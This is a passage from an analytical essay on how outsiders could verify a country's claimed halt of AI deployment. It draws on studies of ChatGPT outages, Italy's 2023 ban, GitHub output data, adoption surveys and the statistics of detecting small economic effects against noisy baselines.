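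Foreign suppliers and customers would notice when their orders stopped going through, and engineers anywhere can run automatic checks on public websites. The failures would begin within seconds of the shutdown and mostly end within hours or days, once engineers had removed the call to the model or found a way around it. If the government announced the halt a month ahead, engineers could make these changes beforehand. A well-prepared halt might therefore cause almost no outages, so their absence would be only weak evidence that the halt wasn't genuine.

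Some effects would come later. Where AI agents had been watching for faults and writing the repairs, ordinary breakdowns would take longer to fix. An analyst would need months of records to see that outages were lasting longer, and would have to allow for outages unrelated to the halt.

### Shifts in work

Employers would have people do the work that software had been doing, first through overtime and then through hiring. Outsiders can read the job advertisements within a week or two. Official employment figures take longer, and they come from the government whose word is in doubt.

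Companies cannot simply call back the people they dismissed. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They counted only announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason. That leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left, where there may be nobody to call back.

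*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, suggests where dismissed staff might be. It covers people who left call centres in middle-income countries for other jobs. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises. Many of those now earning less would presumably return for a good enough offer, but they would have to give notice and then learn systems that had changed since they left. The LessWrong post mentions a few prominent companies that dismissed call-centre workers and rehired them shortly afterwards, so recall is at least possible after a short absence.

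Some of the work would go abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Well before a halted country published employment figures, a receiver might hear that its calls were being answered in Manila.

New staff shorten the queues, so the evidence of a halt shifts from failed services to the extra work people are doing. Six months into a real halt, the bank might be answering promptly again, but with a much larger payroll. The extra staff should remain until the halt ends, unless the bank finds a way to manage with fewer.

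### Why losses shrink on the way to the customer

The analysts in the opening example also counted software releases, and treated a near stop as a sign that the sender was honest. Even a genuine halt probably wouldn't reduce releases that much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output.

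The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that edit code while the programmer watches; and agents that work alone until a task is finished. Together they raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The last column shows how far each kind of output would fall if it returned to its old level.

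| Output | Multiple of old level after adopting all the tools | Fall on returning to old level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In their model, if the output of one stage changes by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays fixed, the output of the next stage changes by a factor of

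(*θA*<sup>−3</sup> + 1 − *θ*)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *θ* measures how heavily the next stage relies on the one before, and the exponents follow from the 0.25. Take *θ* = 0.5 as an illustration. Doubling the code then raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The effect on users was even weaker. Demirer and colleagues also followed four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A receiver who tracked app use would not have noticed when coding agents arrived, and so might well miss a halt that removed them.

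Commits look like a better indicator because a 64% fall is easier to see than a 23% one, but outsiders can count them only in public projects. The study relies mainly on public projects too, and does not cover software that companies write for internal use. Its estimates describe developers who adopted the tools, so a whole country's output would fall by less. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

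Their model also explains why live services are more revealing. A tool used close to the final output affects it more, because fewer human stages follow to dampen the gain. The bank's phone assistant speaks directly to the customer, so the customer feels the full effect of losing it.

### Withdrawal is not adoption in reverse

The falls in the table are for programmers who go back to their old methods at their old speed. Programmers may be slower than that, because some of their colleagues have left, some of their skills are rusty, and they have to maintain a great deal of code that an agent wrote and perhaps nobody read closely. Thoughtworks tells managers that if a team's speed halves the moment its AI assistant fails, the team may have gaps in its documentation and training.

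If the amount of code falls below its level before AI, the same equation gives much larger losses. With *θ* still 0.5, halving the code from that old level cuts the next stage's output by 39%, while doubling it raises output by 21%. Extra code can raise output by at most 26%, but with no code at all, the next stage stops.

The losses from withdrawing AI can also be smaller than the gains from adopting it, at least for a while. Software that agents have already written keeps running, and people can still use manuals that AI has already translated.

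A receiver therefore can't estimate the losses from a halt by simply reversing a published estimate of AI's benefits. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Some of those firms could still depend on it. A company that replaced its recorded phone menu with an AI assistant, at the same cost and with the same results, has gained nothing, but if it has since scrapped the menu, it will lose its automated phone service when the assistant stops.

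### What adoption figures count

The best-known American figure for AI use comes from the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses. In early December Lichtenberg reported that 25.0% of US establishments were using AI, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, and that until recently its examples included machine learning and voice recognition. The survey therefore counts a shop that asked a chatbot once in that period to write a poster the same as a payment company that can't screen a transaction without AI.

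Changing the wording of the Bureau's survey question can change measured AI adoption without making any business more dependent on AI. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it broadened the question, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead since 19 October 2026, with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence.

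Surveys of workers give larger shares, but the shares shrink as the questions get closer to measuring dependence. As of August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Time is a better measure than headcount. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey that estimated in May that workers spent 6.3% of their total hours using generative AI and saved 2.2% of those hours by doing so.

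Of these figures, the 2.2% comes closest to measuring dependence. It equals about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, which is roughly the extra time workers would need if everyone went back to working as before. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), published by Gallup, reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing. Most people can still do both without AI. But the estimate leaves out assistants that answer calls by themselves, because no employee spends working hours on those calls.

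An average also hides where the losses would fall. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers each save eight or more hours a week and together account for more than half of all hours saved. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance use AI daily, against 8% to 17% in most other industries. Analysts would therefore do better to watch a few software companies and banks than the national accounts.

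Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Revelio Labs finds that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which is consistent with AI having taken over some calls. Yet The Straits Times reports that Philippine outsourcing is still growing. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the 5.3% figure would not measure the share of calls that would go unanswered in a halt, because AI may also handle calls in centres that have kept all their staff.

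China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, over half its population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). This official figure comes from a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, in which 76% of users said they used AI to answer questions. Only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to a fuller account of the report, 郑's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026). Someone who loses a chatbot that answers questions can usually go back to a search engine.

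Figures for AI use in factories can overstate how much they depend on large models. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, AI had reached 34.2% of key uses in Chinese manufacturing, but only 10.6% of larger manufacturers were using large AI models. Much of the other AI in use is presumably older and narrower technology, such as cameras that spot faulty parts. A halt that covered only large models would leave those cameras running, and a receiver who expected a third of Chinese manufacturing to suffer would wrongly conclude that Beijing was lying.

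Neither country's figures measure how people would respond on the first day after a shutdown, or how much work would still be undone by that evening. That can be observed only when people lose access to AI, and outages and bans have occasionally cut off one service at a time.

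## What real interruptions of AI services have shown

Economists have studied ChatGPT outages lasting minutes or hours and the four weeks in 2023 when Italy blocked the service. People relied on AI much less then than they do now, and it mostly advised workers instead of doing the work, so the losses are a poor guide to how large they would be in a halt today. The studies are more useful as a test of whether outsiders can see the losses at all. The researchers had an easier job than a receiver would, since they already knew that the service had really stopped, and when.

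### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Exchanges record trades to the millisecond, so trading is one of the best places to look for a small, brief effect. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that trading volume in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They used eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' own institution, Singapore Management University.

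The university has published two figures for the fall in trading volume. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. Either would be substantial. Chong compares the fall with the effect of power cuts. Earlier research found that an outage affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3% to 7% on its first full day.

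Trading volume fell only about half an hour after ChatGPT stopped. The researchers concluded that investors were probably using it to read up on companies before deciding what to do, rather than to place trades. Consistent with this, volume fell further for companies that had released news that day. A twenty-minute outage might therefore not have shown up in the trading data, even if thousands of investors had noticed it.

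*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines private investors' trading in 2,340 US stocks during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, which accounts for differences in trading between stocks and times of day. During outages, private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

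He's estimate is still imprecise, as the figures for volume are compatible with a fall of about 1% to 10%. The sample also leaves out nearly half of the initial stocks, mostly because private investors seldom traded them. The study had no records of individual accounts, so it cannot link any person's use of ChatGPT to their trades. Some investors may have switched to another AI tool during the outages, in which case losing all such tools would have had a larger effect. Lee quotes Cheng making a similar point about today's large financial institutions, which usually have several competing models available.

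Less trading is not the same as lost output, and by some measures the market worked better without ChatGPT. He found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed and volatility fell by 9%, and suggests that ChatGPT leads many investors to the same opinion at the same time. But *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, another study of ChatGPT outages, found signs that prices reflected new information more slowly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares during the Italian ban. An analyst watching that gap for signs of a halt would therefore not know whether to expect it to widen or narrow.

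### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The Italian case is closer to a deployment halt, although it covered only one company's chatbot. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, and restored the service on 28 April after meeting some of the authority's demands. The order came without warning and was unrelated to the Italian economy, so researchers could treat it as something like an experiment and compare Italy with neighbouring countries.

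Two teams looked for its effects on GitHub, where public projects keep a dated record of each programmer's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found no general fall in output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that output fell by 6.4%. The two teams found opposite effects for inexperienced programmers.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
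|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, four weeks after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of productive actions a user took that week |
| All users | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
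| Less experienced users | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |
| More experienced users | No general change, but fewer issues closed | No significant change |

In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, about 23% of users did some productive work on an average day. The ban raised that share by about two percentage points among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. Project owners also accepted a higher proportion of the changes these people proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code that they could not easily recognise or repair, though they say it may just have distracted them. After they corrected for testing many outcomes, the increase in the acceptance rate remained clearly significant, but the rise in output was borderline at best.

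More experienced programmers closed fewer issues (reported faults and requests for changes). Kreitmeir and Raschky regard closing issues as routine work, for which ChatGPT may have been more reliable.

Bonabi and colleagues added up the projects each user created, the sets of changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. They compared Italians with similar French and Portuguese users, matched on factors such as past activity and time on the site. They estimated the loss at 6.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to about 10%. Nearly all of it was among the newest quarter of users, who had still not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the ban, although the evidence for that is weaker.

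Bonabi and colleagues measured the effect of losing access to ChatGPT, but they present the 6.4% as the amount by which access raises productivity. The novices' slow recovery suggests that some of the loss came from the interruption itself.

### Why two studies of one ban disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the shorter one's window. They argue that software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days may be too few to show the effect of losing a tool. This is reasonable in general, but it does not fit their own week-by-week estimates. They found the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no loss. The estimated falls in the second and third weeks were 2.9% and 0.7%, neither distinguishable from zero, and the fall in the fourth was 7.4%.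 Something besides the length of the window must therefore explain the difference.

The results may differ partly because the two teams counted activity differently. A programmer who saves twelve sets of changes one day and ten the next is active on both days by Kreitmeir and Raschky's yes-or-no measure, but the other team's measure shows output falling by a sixth. GitHub activity is also very uneven. Italians in the larger study averaged about six productive actions a week, with a standard deviation of 17, so a minority of very busy users accounts for much of the total. If those users slowed down without stopping, total output would fall while the number of active people stayed the same. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried measures that were not yes-or-no and report similar results.

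The two teams also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky split users at the median, so their less experienced half includes people who had been on GitHub for six years. Bonabi and colleagues count only the newest quarter as novices. Averaging over the broader group could shrink a large loss among real beginners, but would not by itself turn it into a gain.

Then there are the comparison countries and the calendar. The ban began a week before Good Friday. Kreitmeir and Raschky stopped on the Thursday, while Bonabi and colleagues carried on through Easter and adjusted for the number of working days in each country. When the effect is only a few per cent, a small difference in how Italian and Portuguese programmers wind down for a holiday could account for a good deal of it. (Kreitmeir and Raschky did check the week before Easter 2022, and found nothing like their 2023 results.)

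Even within one paper, the result depends on the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared experienced Italians with foreigners working on the same projects and found that the Italians' daily chance of contributing to a project fell by about a fifth. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2023, apparently had a different result, which Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* as a short-term effect on programmers' output, followed by a recovery after a few days.

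Anyone with an internet connection can use GitHub's public records, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had a first paper out within weeks of the ban. A receiver's analysts could work just as fast. But Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in April 2023 that coding dipped and recovered, and in their 2024 version that it did not fall overall. Bonabi and colleagues later estimated that it fell by 6.4%. An analyst's conclusion would therefore have depended on which version or paper they relied on, even though everyone agreed that the ban was real.

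### How people got round the ban

Many Italians looked for ways to regain access to ChatGPT. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches for VPNs in Italy with those in the rest of the European Union. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52.2 points higher on Google's standardised scale than they would otherwise have been. The difference faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people had found a VPN.

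Searches show interest in VPNs but don't measure their use, for which Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get daily figures. They did have figures for Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Over the working week, about 9.4% more Italians connected to Tor through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to identify. Ordinary Tor use barely changed.

Bonabi and colleagues did not measure VPN use. To check whether it had distorted their results, they repeated the analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have had a VPN yet, and got similar estimates. The Google data weaken this check, because Italians searched for VPNs most on the first working day. If some of the people counted as cut off still had ChatGPT, the average understates the loss to those who really were cut off.

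A simple calculation shows how much larger it might have been. Let *u* be the share of programmers who used ChatGPT before the ban, *v* the share of those users who got round it, and *e* the average loss of output among users who were really cut off. If nobody else was affected, the measured fall is

*u* × (1 − *v*) × *e*.

If 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and half of them got round the ban, only 15% lost access. An average fall in output of 6.4% across all programmers would then mean that each of those who lost access produced about 43% less. These shares are hypothetical, and 43% looks too high for a 2023 chatbot, so perhaps more programmers were using it or fewer got round the ban. Without knowing the real shares, nobody can work out the effect on an individual from the average.

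Programmers could also turn to other AI tools, though the two teams disagree about which. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe until later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right about Bard at least.

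GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. To test whether Italians had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. The researchers consider these drops similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference could be chance, but some switching would also make the drop smaller in the first group.

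Citizens who ignore a sincere government's halt can make it look fake. If the Italian government had been trying to convince a rival that Italians had given up ChatGPT, each person who used a VPN to reach it would have made the country's sacrifice look smaller than the government intended.

### Share prices and financial analysts

In a 2023 paper on the Italian ban's effect on the stock market, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the European Union and Britain by industry, size and profitability. Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, lost about 9% of their value during the ban relative to their foreign counterparts. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

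A fall of 9% is far too big to be the value of the work that went undone. A company whose shares are worth fifteen times its yearly profits would have lost only about 0.6% of its value if it had earned nothing during the month of the ban. Investors must have been reacting mainly to what they thought the ban implied about the future. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors may still have been worried about regulation. A convincing lie about coming restrictions could presumably have caused a similar fall.

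Bertomeu and colleagues' evidence on financial analysts is closer to a measure of output. Analysts in Italy and analysts abroad often cover the same Italian company, so comparing them removes most of the effect of events at the company. In a sample of 177 analysts and 112 companies, analysts based in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. Analysts may also have had more trouble than programmers getting round the ban, because many large companies don't allow VPNs on their networks.

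The version published in 2025 also applied measures designed to detect AI-written text to the analysts' reports. The reports from Italy showed less AI use during the ban, and the analysts' forecasts became less accurate. A receiver could use this method wherever the halted country publishes enough text. Its advantage over counting forecasts is that a decline in AI-written text is evidence that people have stopped using AI even where stopping does them no harm. But writers who knew about the method could easily defeat it by editing their drafts.

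### Ten people and four days

The studies of outages and bans contain little about what people do when an assistant disappears. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The participants kept diaries and then gave interviews.

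Much of what they reported would be invisible from outside. One participant stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another gave up on organising information, which the model normally did. The English teacher was nervous about how long it took to find materials, and the slower pace led to rearranged schedules or overtime. Several went back to search engines and found them laborious. Some asked other people for help, which they had been reluctant to do, and two found it more useful than asking a model.

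Others waited, including one participant who told the researchers about putting things off until the study was over. Waiting makes sense when people know the date the model will return, but is much less useful when they don't. A short interruption can therefore cause less lasting loss than its length would suggest, because people catch up afterwards. It can also make people look more helpless than they would be after a month of practice without the model.

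The study is limited as evidence of dependence. Oh and colleagues chose people who already used language models heavily, and did not measure how much work they got done. The 200 diary entries don't show how often people missed the models, because 200 was the minimum required of ten people writing five a day. One student said that taking part would have been impossible with a coding assignment due that week. If others felt the same, the people with the most to lose stayed out of the study or chose a quiet week for it.

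### The morning of 3 September 2026

On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at overlapping times. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic's status page recorded raised error rates for several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC, and xAI's recorded Grok outages from 13:30. OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from shortly before 15:00. Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*, reported that by 15:49 OpenAI had applied a fix and most Claude models had recovered, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had not, and xAI was still reporting an outage. Claude and Grok had problems for well over two hours, but all three services were disrupted at once for only about an hour at most before recovery began.

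Three AI services failed together on a Thursday morning in the United States, when many people would have been at work. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) said that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India.

Those numbers show little more than that people noticed. A complaint takes a few seconds and could come from a programmer who can't work or from someone who wanted a recipe. The American total was more than twelve times the Indian one, but it was evening in India, and people in the two countries may differ in how readily they report a fault. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed an outage, and CircleID found no Gemini incident that day in Google's published service history. Gemini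 may have had a fault that Google did not record, or people may have blamed the wrong service.

No one appears to have published an estimate of the output lost that morning. Researchers could estimate it using the methods they used on the earlier outages, comparing trading or coding during those hours with the same hours on other days. Until they do, there is evidence that the largest simultaneous failure discussed here annoyed people, but not that it caused economic damage.

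The Italian ban shows why complaints should not be treated as equivalent to measured disruption. Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, and some feared for the country's competitiveness. Kreitmeir and Raschky quote these complaints in the same paper that finds no general fall in output. The programmers may have been right about their own work, but a receiver who relied on their posts would have expected much more disruption than either team found.

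The September failures also show how little outsiders can tell about causes. None of the three companies identified a common cause, and the big cloud providers reported no major incidents at the time. CircleID could not tell whether the companies shared a hidden weak point or failed on the same morning by chance. A receiver's analysts would have seen the same error messages whether the machines had broken down or a government had ordered them shut down.

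### Features that Chinese companies switched off

Chinese AI companies have also deliberately stopped parts of their services. During the national university entrance exam (the *gaokao*) in June 2025 and again in 2026, they suspended features that candidates might use to cheat, such as answering a question from a photograph. In July 2026, Chinese services withdrew custom agents, versions of an assistant set up for a particular role or task.

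Outsiders confirmed the exam suspensions by trying the features in the apps. They did not need to look for economic effects, which would have been small because the companies had stopped only a narrow set of functions for a few days. Most people could still use chatbots for other tasks.

Opening the apps was the kind of direct test that Baker and colleagues considered for international agreements. They warned that such tests miss systems kept from the public. That limitation did not matter here, because exam authorities only needed to know that candidates could not use the feature, and candidates had the same apps as everyone else.

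When custom agents were withdrawn, anyone who opened the app could see that an agent had gone, but its owner might have typed the same instructions into an ordinary chatbot and been back at work within minutes. To judge how much work the withdrawal had stopped, an analyst would have to know what people did next.

### What changes over months and across a whole country

Nearly all these interruptions were short, affected one company's service or a few features, or were easy to get round. A national halt lasting months could do much more damage because it would affect far more people and be harder to get round.

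The formula from the Italian ban gives a rough idea of how much that last change could matter. If 60% of programmers lost access instead of 15%, and each of them still lost the invented 43% of their output, average output would fall by about 26%, four times as much as in 2023. The real figure could be higher because today's coding agents do more of the work than ChatGPT did then, or lower because late adopters may have less use for AI than early ones.

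The longest interruption in any of these studies lasted four weeks. Over those weeks, Bonabi and colleagues' estimates of the losses neither steadily worsened nor steadily improved, so they don't show losses building up or fading as people adapt. Nobody has observed a third month. By then, losses might shrink because employers have hired enough people to cover the work, or grow because they have used up whatever slack carried them through the first month.

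The effects that researchers did find depended on a comparison with a place or time that still had ChatGPT. One study compared outages with normal days, and both GitHub studies compared Italians with other Europeans. If a halt works as its supporters hope, the receiver stops its own AI in return and others may follow, so few similar countries may soon still be running AI. The sender's losses would then be harder to measure just when the receiver had given up the most in exchange for them.

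No one in these cases had a strong reason to fake the interruption. OpenAI had nothing to gain by pretending that ChatGPT was down, and Italy's regulator wanted to protect personal data and had no rival to reassure. The studies can therefore help show whether a real stoppage causes losses that outsiders can see, but not whether a fake one would cause the same losses.

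## When the evidence is too noisy to read

Unlike the researchers who studied ChatGPT outages and the Italian ban, a receiver has to infer a cause from its effects. If the receiver's analysts notice that hold times have risen or software output has fallen, they must decide whether a halt is the reason.

Analysts can detect disruption only by comparing an indicator with its *baseline*, the level it would have had without the halt. Nobody can observe that level, so analysts estimate it, usually from the indicator's past. If a bank normally answers its phones in 40 seconds on Mondays and 25 on Thursdays, a wait of 38 seconds on the first Thursday of a halt is about 50% longer than normal. An analyst who compared it with the Monday figure would think service had improved slightly.

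### Three days or a month

Even a good baseline leaves some daily variation unexplained. Suppose an indicator varies around its baseline with a standard deviation of 3%, and its errors are unrelated from day to day. Over several days the errors partly cancel, so the average is more reliable than a single reading. The average's typical error, called the standard error, is 3% divided by √*n* after *n* days.

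By chance alone, the average would fall at least two standard errors below the baseline about once in 44 tries, and at least three about once in 740. Analysts who watch many indicators need the three-standard-error threshold, because checking 40 indicators every day against the two-standard-error threshold would produce nearly one false alarm a day.

Suppose a halt lowers the indicator by 5.6%, as ChatGPT outages did to private investors' trading in He's study. After one day, the fall is 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. After three days, it is 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

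Suppose that 16% of workers use AI daily, as Gallup reports for the United States, and that each of them loses 10% of their output when it stops. Total output then falls by 1.6%. A fall of *d* per cent reaches three standard errors after (9/*d*)² days, or about 32 days in this case. Noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so the analysts would have only about an even chance of measuring a fall of three standard errors by day 32.

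A month is also long enough for people to adapt. If employers have hired staff and found other software by then, the loss may have shrunk to 1%, and a steady loss of 1% takes 81 days to detect. The sender's economy could therefore be recovering from the halt while the receiver is still collecting evidence of it.

Real errors are seldom independent, which makes the wait longer. A flu outbreak that keeps staff at home on Tuesday will probably keep them there on Wednesday, so Wednesday's figure adds less new information than it seems to. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is *r*, and it fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the variance of a long average grows by a factor of roughly

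(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5 the factor is three, and the 32 days become about three months. With *r* = 0.8 the factor is nine, and the receiver must wait about nine months. For the larger fall of 5.6%, a correlation of 0.5 lengthens the wait only from three days to a week.

Waiting doesn't help if the baseline is wrong. If analysts have misjudged the economy's trend by 1%, every day's comparison contains the same error, and averaging doesn't remove it. If the baseline has a standard error of 1%, a fall of 1.6% can never amount to more than 1.6 standard errors.

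### How often AI fails by accident

AI services fail so often that a burst of complaints is poor evidence of a halt. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives US figures from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Ookla counted a day as high-disruption when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four leading AI services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

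Therefore, 43% of the days in that quarter were high-disruption days for Claude. If an American halt had begun during the quarter, analysts would have learned little from the complaints, because they had almost an even chance of seeing them without a halt.

But the count probably overstates how unreliable Claude had become. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, when it had fewer users. If Ookla took the median over the whole study period, those months made it easier for later days to qualify. ChatGPT's median daily reports nearly halved between April 2025 and April 2026.

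The companies' status pages show less disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found that over the 90 days to early September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude website, or about eight hours without service for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. OpenAI listed 36 incidents for July and 19 for August. The companies update these pages themselves, often late. During the failures of 3 September, complaints rose before the official entries appeared.

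If an indicator fell by 5.6% during each of the 13 hours of outages in 90 days, its average for the quarter would be only about 0.03% lower. But an outage can distort a single day's reading. According to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had elevated error rates for four hours and 24 minutes that day, starting just before 7 a.m. in Washington. If the American government had announced a halt at that time, the errors would have looked like compliance until the service recovered.

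Companies usually explain their outages, but a receiver can't rely on explanations from the side it suspects. After the September failures, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to affected "compute partners". These accounts may well be true, but analysts abroad could not have checked them that morning.

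Accidents can also distort indicators of software activity. Orosz (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that GitHub's reliability was down to 86% in April 2026, by one outside tracker's measure. A sudden drop in the number of changes programmers save there could therefore be due to an outage alone. GitHub's leadership blamed a 3.5-fold increase in load, which Orosz's headline attributes to AI. If so, a real halt might make GitHub work better for human programmers, which would slightly offset the drop that analysts were looking for.

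### Other shocks, and the announcement itself

Larger disturbances come from outside the AI industry. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) reports that annual growth in Chinese retail sales dropped from 6.4% in May 2025 to 1.3% in November, as subsidies for cars and appliances ran down. If Beijing had halted its AI that summer, an analyst might have blamed the halt for a five-percentage-point slowdown that would have happened anyway.

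Analysts can distinguish a recession from an AI halt by how widely the damage spreads across the economy. A recession should hurt builders and hotels as well as software companies, while a halt should mostly hurt businesses that depend on AI. The comparison works less well after a few months, because software workers who have lost income also spend less on hotels.

A strike at a call centre produces the same queue as an AI halt, but unions usually announce strikes, and most strikes affect one employer or industry. Holidays are also easy to allow for when analysts know the dates. They are harder to allow for when they move, as Lunar New Year does between January and February, or when a government adds one at short notice.

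Sanctions and tariffs are harder to separate from a halt, because rivals tense enough to demand a halt may be imposing them at the same time. Chinese exports sent directly to the United States were 20–30% below the previous year's level every month from April 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Exporters had also rushed to ship goods before American tariffs took effect, which made early 2025 look stronger. Companies warned of an AI halt might similarly run their coding agents around the clock in the final week before it. An analyst who used that week as the baseline would overestimate how much activity fell.

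Cyberattacks may be the hardest disruptions to tell from a halt. They begin suddenly and hit online services first, and embarrassed victims often say little about them. They are also especially likely to coincide with a deployment halt, since a government would most plausibly order a halt in an emergency. If AI systems had just attacked the country's banks, customers would lose service whether or not the government then switched those systems off.

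The announcement alone can also cause disruption. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes Claude failing one Monday morning during a surge of new users. A campaign had been urging people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to supply American defence networks. News about OpenAI had apparently helped to overload Claude, though nobody had ordered either company to halt.

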